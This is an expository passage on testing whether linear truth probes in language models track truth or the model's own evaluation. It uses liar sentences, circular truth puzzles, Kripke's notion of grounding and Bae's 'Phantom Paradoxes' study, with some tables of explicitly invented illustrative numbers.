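The simplest liar contains the word "false" and the simplest truth-teller contains "true", so a probe that responded only to those words would separate the two perfectly. Adding "not" gives a second version of each:

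| | Contains "false" | Contains "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | This sentence is false. | This sentence is not true. |
| Truth-teller | This sentence is not false. | This sentence is true. |

Each type now contains "false", "true" and "not" exactly once, so no weighted sum of these words can score both liars below both truth-tellers. For the same reason, no weighted sum of role and required answer could recover the secret bit in Jayabahu's game.

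"This sentence is false" and "This sentence is not true" aren't quite equivalent. If a liar sentence is neither true nor false, the first wording describes itself incorrectly, while the second seems to describe itself correctly. A model that follows this reasoning could evaluate the two differently, so a researcher should measure its evaluation of each wording separately.

The test should also include ordinary sentences that use the words "true" and "false," such as "It is false that Lima is in Norway," which is true, and "It is true that Lima is in Norway," which is false. Because their truth values are known, these sentences show how much the word "false" moves the probe's score in sentences that aren't paradoxical.

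Bae's comparison of truth scores shows that even a careful design can contain a confound. His natural-language set has 64 self-referential items, including liars, truth-tellers and harmless sentences. In the pairs he used for the comparison, every item whose correct answer was "true" began with "At least one is the case", and every item whose answer was "false" began with "Both are the case". A difference in scores could therefore come from the opening words, and Bae says the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the correct answer.

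Contradictions are a useful control because a truth probe may not treat them like other falsehoods. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a truth probe on Gemma 3 4B distinguished impossible statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for impossible against ordinary false statements was 0.20. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probe did rank the two groups differently, but in the reverse of the order used to compute the AUC. If both figures use the same order, the impossible statements mostly scored between the false ones and the true ones.

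A liar sentence might then get a middling score only because it resembles a contradiction, and contradictions are false. The test needs a separate control for nonsense for a similar reason. In the same model, the direction of a probe trained to detect impossibility partly overlapped with the direction for nonsensical sentences, though the two remained distinguishable. The comparison used only 15 topics and one small model, so other models may arrange these categories differently.

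Each type needs many phrasings, such as "The sentence you are now reading is false." If scores within a type have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two types' mean scores is about ±0.37 with five phrasings of each type and ±0.19 with 20. Even 20 phrasings may give a less precise estimate than 20 independent sentences would, since they all repeat the same idea.

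### Fixing the settings before the run

With 30 layers, two token positions and three ways of fitting a direction, a researcher has 180 probes to choose from. If each probe has a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by luck, about nine will show one. A researcher who tries them all and reports the clearest result will nearly always have a striking pattern to report, even if luck is the only cause.

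Bae avoided this by choosing layers with data unrelated to his test. For each layer of each model, he fitted a difference-in-means direction to 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. He used only layers where the direction reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on held-out arithmetic statements. For his main measure he used the single best layer, which was 16 of 32 in one model and 47 of 80 in another. He also archived his plan for analysing the activations before he read any from the main study.

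The same procedure would work for liar sentences. The researcher could choose the layer using sums and harmless self-reference, since a layer that works only for simple sentences like "Lima is in Peru" might be too early. It is safer to read the activation at the closing full stop than at the last word, which is "false" in the simplest liar sentence. The activation at the full stop can still carry information about that word, so the balanced wordings are still necessary.

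Choosing a threshold is harder, because an unfamiliar format can shift all the scores together, as a chat format did in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests. If every sentence that begins with "This sentence" scores 0.2 lower than an ordinary one, a threshold fitted on city sentences will make the liar look false. One remedy is to place each sentence between the averages of the harmless self-referential ones, using z = w·h + b, the value before the sigmoid:

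scaled score = (z − average z of harmless false sentences) / (average z of harmless true sentences − average z of harmless false sentences)

The scaled score is 0 for a typical harmless false sentence and 1 for a typical harmless true one. If the false and true averages are −4 and 2, a liar sentence with z = −1 scores (−1 + 4)/(2 + 4) = 0.5. The ordinary formula would give σ(−1) = 0.27, which counts as false. The scaled score is meaningful only if the two averages are far enough apart. If the probe can't separate true from false harmless self-referential sentences, the trial should stop there.

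### What each reading predicts

The table compares the truth reading and the representation reading with one proxy, the presence of the word "false". The table applies when probe A is the probe under test.

| Sentence | Truth reading | Representation reading | The word "false" lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false that Lima is in Norway. | high | high, if the model evaluates it correctly | low |
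| This sentence is in Danish. | low | low, if the model evaluates it correctly | high |
| This sentence is in English and is not in English. | low | follows the model's evaluation | high |
| This sentence is false. | no prediction | follows the model's evaluation | low |
| This sentence is not true. | no prediction | follows the model's evaluation | high |
| This sentence is true. | no prediction | follows the model's evaluation | high |
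| This sentence is not false. | no prediction | follows the model's evaluation | low |
| Probe A scores this sentence as false. | wrong whatever the score | follows the model's evaluation | low |
| Probe A scores this sentence as true. | right whatever the score | follows the model's evaluation | high |
| This sentence is lightly boiled. | low or no prediction | follows the model's evaluation | high |

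The truth reading makes no prediction about liar sentences, so no score on one can refute it. A confident score would count against a stronger version, which adds that a truth probe should be undecided whenever a sentence has no truth value. But the evidence against the truth reading comes mostly from ordinary sentences that the model gets wrong. Liar sentences are more useful for distinguishing the representation reading from proxies, since on them the score and the model's evaluation can't agree merely because both are correct.

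The representation reading predicts nothing definite until someone measures how the model evaluates the liar sentence. In *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026), five models rated "This sentence is false" five times each. Each time, they gave separate ratings from 0 to 1 for how true, how indeterminate and how false it was, and the three ratings didn't have to add up to 1.

| Model | True | Indeterminate | False | Repetitions with these ratings |
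|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4 of 5 |

The fifth model, Qwen, changed its position between repetitions. A researcher therefore can't assume that all models have the same "view of the liar", or even that a given model has one.

In every row, the ratings for "true" and "false" are equal. A two-class probe outputs one number, and if that number reflects the balance between true and false, it should be near the middle for all four models. The models differ in indeterminacy, which such a probe can't measure. The test works better on a model that leans towards one answer, or that answers differently for different wordings.

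To measure the model's lean, the researcher could ask it whether each sentence is true or false, record the probability of each answer, and average over both orders of the two options. The activations should come from a separate run. If the question comes before the activation that the probe reads, that activation may already reflect the model's upcoming answer, and the probe could match the answer for that reason alone.

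Another approach is to try to change the model's evaluation of the liar sentence. The prompt could include a passage arguing that the sentence is simply false, as the medieval philosopher John Buridan held, or that it has no truth value. If the representation reading is right, the probe's score should move with the model's separately measured evaluation, and by a similar amount. The test also needs neutral passages of the same length, because Schouten and colleagues found that truth directions are sensitive to context, so the added text might move the score whatever it argued.

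### Telling the patterns apart

The next table uses invented numbers for three hypothetical probes, P, Q and R, on the same model. All three are accurate on ordinary sentences and on harmless self-referential ones. Each cell for a probe contains two scores, one for the phrasing "This sentence" and one for "The sentence you are now reading". The second column is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked, averaged over the two phrasings.

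| Ending | Model's answer | Probe P | Probe Q | Probe R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ... is false. (liar) | 0.20 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.09 |
| ... is not true. (liar) | 0.26 | 0.24, 0.30 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.92 |
| ... is true. (truth-teller) | 0.81 | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.35, 0.67 |
| ... is not false. (truth-teller) | 0.74 | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.88, 0.26 |

On "This sentence is false" and "This sentence is true" alone, P and Q look almost the same. Both give the liar a low score and the truth-teller a high one, and anyone who tested only those two sentences might conclude that both probes reflect the model's view. Three comparisons over the whole table separate the probes:

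| | Probe P | Probe Q | Probe R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for liars minus average for truth-tellers | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Average with "false" minus average with "true" | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.03 |
| Average gap between the two phrasings | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Q responds to the word "false". It gives "This sentence is not true" a high score although the model answers that the sentence is probably false, and it makes the opposite mistake on "This sentence is not false". P follows the model's answers in all four rows, as the representation reading predicts. R's averages are close to 0.5 for both types, but its scores differ widely between phrasings that mean the same thing. A researcher who reported only averages could mistake R for a probe that gives paradoxes a value of one half.

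P's pattern is still only a correlation in one model. Another feature that separates liar sentences from truth-teller sentences, such as how often writers call them paradoxes, could produce the same scores. The best check is a second model that evaluates the sentences differently. Suppose it answers that both liar sentences are probably true and both truth-teller sentences are probably false. If a probe trained the same way on that model scores the liar sentences high and the truth-teller sentences low, the wording can't be the cause of the reversal, because the sentences haven't changed. If the probe still scores the liar sentences low, either it is tracking something other than the model's evaluation or the answers are a bad measure of that evaluation.

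Accuracy on diagonal sentences can't help a researcher choose between P, Q and R, because each is bound to be wrong about its own diagonal sentence. The researcher can still compare the scores on those sentences with the model's answers.

### Two explanations for erratic scores

A probe normally gives the same score each time it runs on the same activation, so "erratic" means that similar sentences get very different scores, as with probe R. The sentences may be too different from the training set, or the model may not consistently represent them as true or false.

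In the first case, the training data did not determine how the probe should score such activations. Suppose true training sentences lie near (3, 0) and false ones near (−3, 0), with the second entry always between −1 and 1. Two probes fitted on slightly different samples might have the directions (1, 0.02) and (1, −0.02), both with b = 0. A true sentence at (3, 1) scores 0.95 on both. But a liar sentence at (0, 100) has w·h = 2 on one probe and −2 on the other, so it scores 0.88 and 0.12. The small difference between the probes had almost no effect on the training sentences, but it determines whether the liar sentence is classified as true or false. Rewording the sentence could change the score just as much.

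In the second case, the probe works as intended and the model's representation changes with the phrasing. The model might represent one version of the sentence as a false claim and another as a correct remark about paradoxes. Qwen's changing ratings in *From Scalars to Tensors* make this plausible for Jansma's trial, though his model may not be the one that gave those ratings.

Refitting the probe can help show whether its scores vary across phrasings of the liar sentence because of the training sample or because of the model. The researcher draws 50 random samples from the training sentences, fits a probe to each, and runs all 50 on the same liar sentence. If their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, the training data don't determine how to score that sentence. If all 50 probes score one phrasing at about 0.1 and another at about 0.9, chance differences between samples can't explain the variation.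 In that case, if the model has no stable assessment of the sentence, its answers should vary across phrasings in the same way.

The 50 probes could agree because they share a fault. If every training sentence was about geography, for example, all 50 might misread the word "false" in the same way. A follow-up test would add harmless self-referential sentences, both true and false, to the training set, with the words "true", "false", "probe" and "score" appearing equally often in the true and false sentences. If the scores on liar sentences then become consistent, the original scatter came from a poorly trained probe. If they stay erratic while the probe classifies new harmless sentences correctly, the more likely explanation is that the model's representation of liar sentences is unsettled.

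## Circular statements that have a definite answer

Some circular statements have exactly one consistent answer, which doesn't depend on the probe. This makes them more useful than liar sentences or the diagonal sentences in Jansma's trial, which can't show how well a probe follows truth. A probe that reads out truth should give the consistent answer, whereas a probe that reads what the model represents should give it only if the model has worked it out. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae compared circular puzzles with rewritten versions that have the same answer.

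### A circle with one solution

Take three statements:

A: "B is true."

B: "C is false."

C: "A is false and B is true."

If A is true, then B is true, so C is false. These values are consistent, because C claims both that A is false and that B is true, and A is true. If A is false, then B is false, which makes C true. But C claims that B is true, so C would also have to be false. The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false.

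Other circles have no solution, or more than one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Max is right exactly when he is wrong, as with the liar. If each instead says that the other's claim is true, they can both be right or both be wrong, as with the truth-teller. The wording looks much the same in every case, so a reader has to work through the possibilities to count the solutions.

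### Starting from "unknown"

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) describes a way to evaluate such statements. Every claim about truth starts as "unknown". In the first round, sentences that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white", get their values from the facts. In the next round, "'Snow is white' is true" gets a value, and so on. For compound sentences, Kripke used rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. If P is unknown, so is "not P". "P and Q" is true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and otherwise unknown. "P or Q" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

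Under these rules, filling in an unknown value never reverses an earlier result, so a sentence that has a value keeps it. The process reaches a fixed point when another round changes nothing, which eventually happens. Kripke proved that this is the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point includes all its values and perhaps some more. A sentence is grounded if it has a value at the least fixed point. "Unknown" here means that a sentence has no truth value, not that it has a third one.

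Sentences can be about themselves or each other and still be grounded. "This sentence is true and Paris is in Poland" is false in the first round, because its second half is false. In one of Kripke's examples, Dean says that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says that everything Dean has said about Watergate is false. If Dean has made at least one other statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false, whatever the truth value of Dean's claim. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true.

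With A, B and C, this process never starts. A needs a value for B, B needs one for C, and C needs one for A or B. All three are still unknown after the first round, so the second round is the same as the first. They are ungrounded even though they have a solution. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical only if it has no value at any fixed point:

| Example | Consistent solutions | Grounded | Paradoxical |
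|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true. | one | yes | no |
| A, B and C | one | no | no |
| Truth-teller | two | no | no |
| Liar | none | no | yes |

Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, draws a tree of what each claim depends on. A claim is grounded if it has a tree whose branches all end in facts. For A to be true, B must be true, so C must be false, and C is false if A is true. This chain loops without reaching a fact or a contradiction. For A to be false, B must be false, so C must be true, but C can be true only if B is true. This is a contradiction, so A can't be false. The liar's trees for being true and being false both contain contradictions, while the truth-teller's trees contain none.

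Repeated guessing doesn't find the solution either. If someone guesses that A, B and C are all true and then keeps re-evaluating all three at once, their values go from true, true, true to true, false, false, then to false, true, false, and then back to the start. Any guess other than the solution eventually enters this loop.

### Three versions of each puzzle

Bae's main comparison used 56 circular systems, each with one solution, and two "twins" of each system with the same solution. The grounded twin replaces the references that close the circle with the values they have in the solution. The constraint twin expresses the same logic as a list of conditions that don't mention truth. For A, B and C, the three versions could look like this:

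| Version | Puzzle |
|---|---|
| Circular | A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "A is false and B is true." |
| Grounded twin | A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "True is false and true is true." |
| Constraint twin | "A is 0 or B is 1", "A is 1 or B is 0", and five more conditions like these |

In the grounded twin, C is false in the first round, which makes B true in the second and A true in the third. The constraint twin has no such starting point, so one has to search for values that satisfy all seven conditions.

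Bae gave the puzzles to four open models, each time asking for the value of one item. The models could answer "true", "false", "underdetermined" (the item has different values in different solutions) or "inconsistent" (there is no solution). Because each of these puzzles has one solution, only "true" or "false" could be correct. Bae also used a second wording of the circular systems and grounded twins, about registers that are on or off.

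### What the models answered

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded versions (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). Bae calls these mistaken reports of a contradiction "phantom paradoxes". The table gives percentages for the circular, grounded and constraint versions, in that order.

| Model | Answered "inconsistent" | Answered correctly |
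|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62, 4, 4 | 17, 71, 13 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55, 44, 23 | 16, 38, 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52, 8, 4 | 30, 83, 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13, 1, 5 | 64, 98, 30 |

The difference between circular and grounded puzzles was positive in all four models, but in Llama-3.2-11B it could have been due to chance.

Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the effect, because every model assigned each circular system a higher likelihood per token than its grounded twin. The effect was about as large for the on-off registers, so it doesn't depend on the word "true". Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either. The constraint twins were harder than the circular systems (18% correct against 32%), but the models called them inconsistent much less often. The most common mistake on the constraint twins was to call them underdetermined.

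Bae suggests that the models treat a circle of truth claims as a contradiction when they can't determine its truth values. That rule gives the right answer for the liar but the wrong one for A, B and C. In 15 of the 56 systems, repeated evaluation reaches the solution from any initial guess, although none of them is grounded. Gemma classified 57% of these as inconsistent, compared with 63% of the other circular systems and 4% of the grounded twins. The verdict therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a system is grounded.

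These are all results about the models' answers, not their activations.

### What the probes found

For each model, Bae used the arithmetic truth direction from the best layer, which had an AUC between 0.977 and 0.990 on held-out arithmetic. He applied this probe to the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The question was worded identically in each circular system and its grounded twin.

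If the probe finds the answer, questions whose correct answer is "true" should score higher than those whose correct answer is "false". The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models.

| Version | AUC for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Grounded twins | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Constraint twins | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Circular systems | 0.44 to 0.51 |

The probes did no better than chance on the circular systems. They were also close to chance on the constraint twins, though Bae hadn't planned that comparison.

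His main measure, the resolution score, compares each circular system directly with its twin:

resolution score = ±(w·h − c) / s

Here c is halfway between the average w·h of the true and false arithmetic statements, and s is the standard deviation within those groups. The sign is plus if the correct answer is "true" and minus if it is "false", so a positive score is always on the side of the correct answer. Grounded twins scored 0.31 higher than circular systems on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.47). The difference was 0.67 in Gemma and about 0.2 in each of the other models.

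For comparison, the probe's AUC on the arithmetic statements is 0.98. If their scores follow two bell curves, the true and false averages are about 2.9 standard deviations apart, and a typical true statement is about 1.45 standard deviations above the threshold. The average gain from grounding a puzzle is then only about a fifth of that 1.45.

### Same answer, different score

The probes recover the correct answer only from the grounded version of each puzzle. If they read out truth, they should do equally well on the circular version, because it has the same correct answer. The view that probes read out what the model represents explains the difference if the model can work through the grounded version while reading it but hasn't solved the circular one by the end of the question.

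The constraint twins support this explanation. They don't mention truth, so circular talk about truth can't cause the probe to fail on them. Like the circular systems, they require searching for the solution, which the model may not finish before it starts to write.

Qwen answered 64% of the circular systems correctly, although its probe was at chance on them. Qwen often reasons at length in its replies, so it may find the solution only while writing. The probe's score at the end of the question therefore doesn't simply predict the model's eventual answer. If the score reflects what the model has worked out so far, a probe applied after the reasoning but before the final answer should do better. Bae recorded the activations needed for this test but did not analyse how they change during the reply.

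The grounded and circular versions of a puzzle have the same answer and similar wording. A defender of the truth reading can reply that the score follows truth only for some sentences, which include the grounded version but not the circular one. But the boundary between them then seems to depend on what the model can work out, as the representation reading predicts.

The probe separates the types of puzzle more reliably than it predicts a model's mistake on a particular puzzle. In Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, as we might expect, the score on circular systems leaned further towards the correct answer when the model didn't answer "inconsistent". The average resolution score in Qwen was −0.05 for other answers and −0.60 for "inconsistent", and in Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.01 and −0.40. There was almost no difference in Llama-3.2-11B, and in Gemma the difference went the other way.

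### Other explanations and weak points

The constants in the grounded twins might reveal the answer, because they come from the solution. A system with many true statements will tend to have "true" written into its twin, and the answer to a question about it will also tend to be "true". In the example above, the grounded twin contains "true" twice, and the correct answer for both A and B is "true". A probe that responded to these words could beat chance even if the model hadn't worked anything out. The register wording doesn't rule this out, since "on" could have the same effect. A better control would compare grounded twins that contain the same constants but have different answers.

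The model may still represent the answer despite the low AUC on circular systems. The directions came from arithmetic, and Poulis and colleagues found that directions learned from simple facts transfer less well to statements that take more steps to check. The model might store the answer along another direction, in a non-linear pattern, or at an earlier token. A probe trained on solved circular systems might find it, though 56 systems are not many for training and testing a probe.

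Even on grounded twins, the probes recovered the answer only modestly. Their AUCs of 0.69 to 0.85 mean that they ranked 15% to 31% of pairs in the wrong order. Bae used layer 47 of Llama-3.3-70B for his main measure. From layer 48, the average resolution score for grounded twins was below zero, so the probe no longer favoured the correct answer on average. The score remained above that for circular systems.

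The evidence is also correlational, because Bae didn't change any activations. A researcher could test whether the model uses the information by copying the activation at the end of the question from a grounded twin into the model's run on the circular system. If the model then answered the circular question correctly more often, that would be evidence that it does. The researcher would also need to copy activations from twins with the opposite answer, to check that the intervention doesn't merely stop the model from answering "inconsistent".

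Three of Bae's predictions failed. One was that the activations for constraint twins would resemble those for grounded twins. He also expected circular systems to cause larger changes between late layers, as if the model kept revising its answer, but the changes were no larger than for grounded twins. Finally, he expected circular systems to spread attention over more of the prompt, but attention was very slightly less spread out. An earlier version of the paper, *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, had found that paradoxes and similar prompts spread attention much more than harmless self-reference did, by about three standard deviations in Llama-3.3-70B. Those groups of prompts differed in wording, which could explain why the effect didn't reappear in the matched twins.

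Bae had run the puzzles in batches, where the other puzzles in a batch can slightly affect a model's calculations. When he reran 256 of them one at a time, only 175 answers stayed the same. But the changes largely cancelled out. Among the circular systems, 19 answers changed to "inconsistent" and 19 changed from it. The difference between circular and grounded puzzles was 27.3 points in the batches and 30.5 in the reruns, so batching can't explain the overall effect, though it does make single answers unreliable.

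The study is a single-author preprint that covers four open models, so other researchers still need to check whether the result holds more widely. Its main set of puzzles can't separate circularity from ungroundedness, because all 56 circular systems are also ungrounded. Puzzles that are circular but can be grounded, like the one about Dean and Nixon, would help separate the two.

### Liars and truth-tellers in plain English

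Bae included his 64 plain-English sentences partly to separate self-reference from ungroundedness. One type reads "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." It can't be true, because its two parts contradict each other, but it can consistently be false. If "Both are" becomes "At least one is", the only consistent value is true, since one of the two parts must be right. Kripke gives an example of the same form, a sentence saying that either it or its negation is true. These sentences are ungrounded because both parts start as unknown, and joining two unknowns with "and" or "or" gives another unknown.

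Most of the results are the models' verdicts. The models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for the ungrounded sentences than for grounded self-referential sentences with the same answers. Qwen correctly called every liar inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined, and it answered every grounded sentence correctly. But it also called all eight "Both are the case" sentences inconsistent, although they are simply false.

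That mistake may have more to do with contradiction than with groundedness. The difference was 37.5 points for sentences whose correct answer was "false" but only 9.4 points for those whose correct answer was "true", and the 9.4-point difference came entirely from Llama-3.2-11B. Because there are only 16 families of wording, Bae treats these results as supporting evidence rather than as a separate test.

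The only comparison of probe scores covers sentences with a single solution, and Bae hadn't planned it as a test. The resolution score averaged 0.38 lower for grounded sentences, the opposite of the result for the main puzzles. This happened because the scores before any change of sign were higher for the grounded sentence in all 16 pairs, in every model, whether the correct answer was "true" or "false". The probe was therefore responding to something other than the answer, perhaps the wording.

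A uniform shift like this can't explain the AUCs for the main puzzles, because it doesn't change the ranking within each type. It does show that comparing average scores between two kinds of self-referential sentence can be misleading, even when both kinds have the same answer.

Bae doesn't report probe scores for the liars and truth-tellers themselves. But he saved the models' activations at every layer for all the prompts and plans to release them, so other researchers could calculate these scores without rerunning the models.
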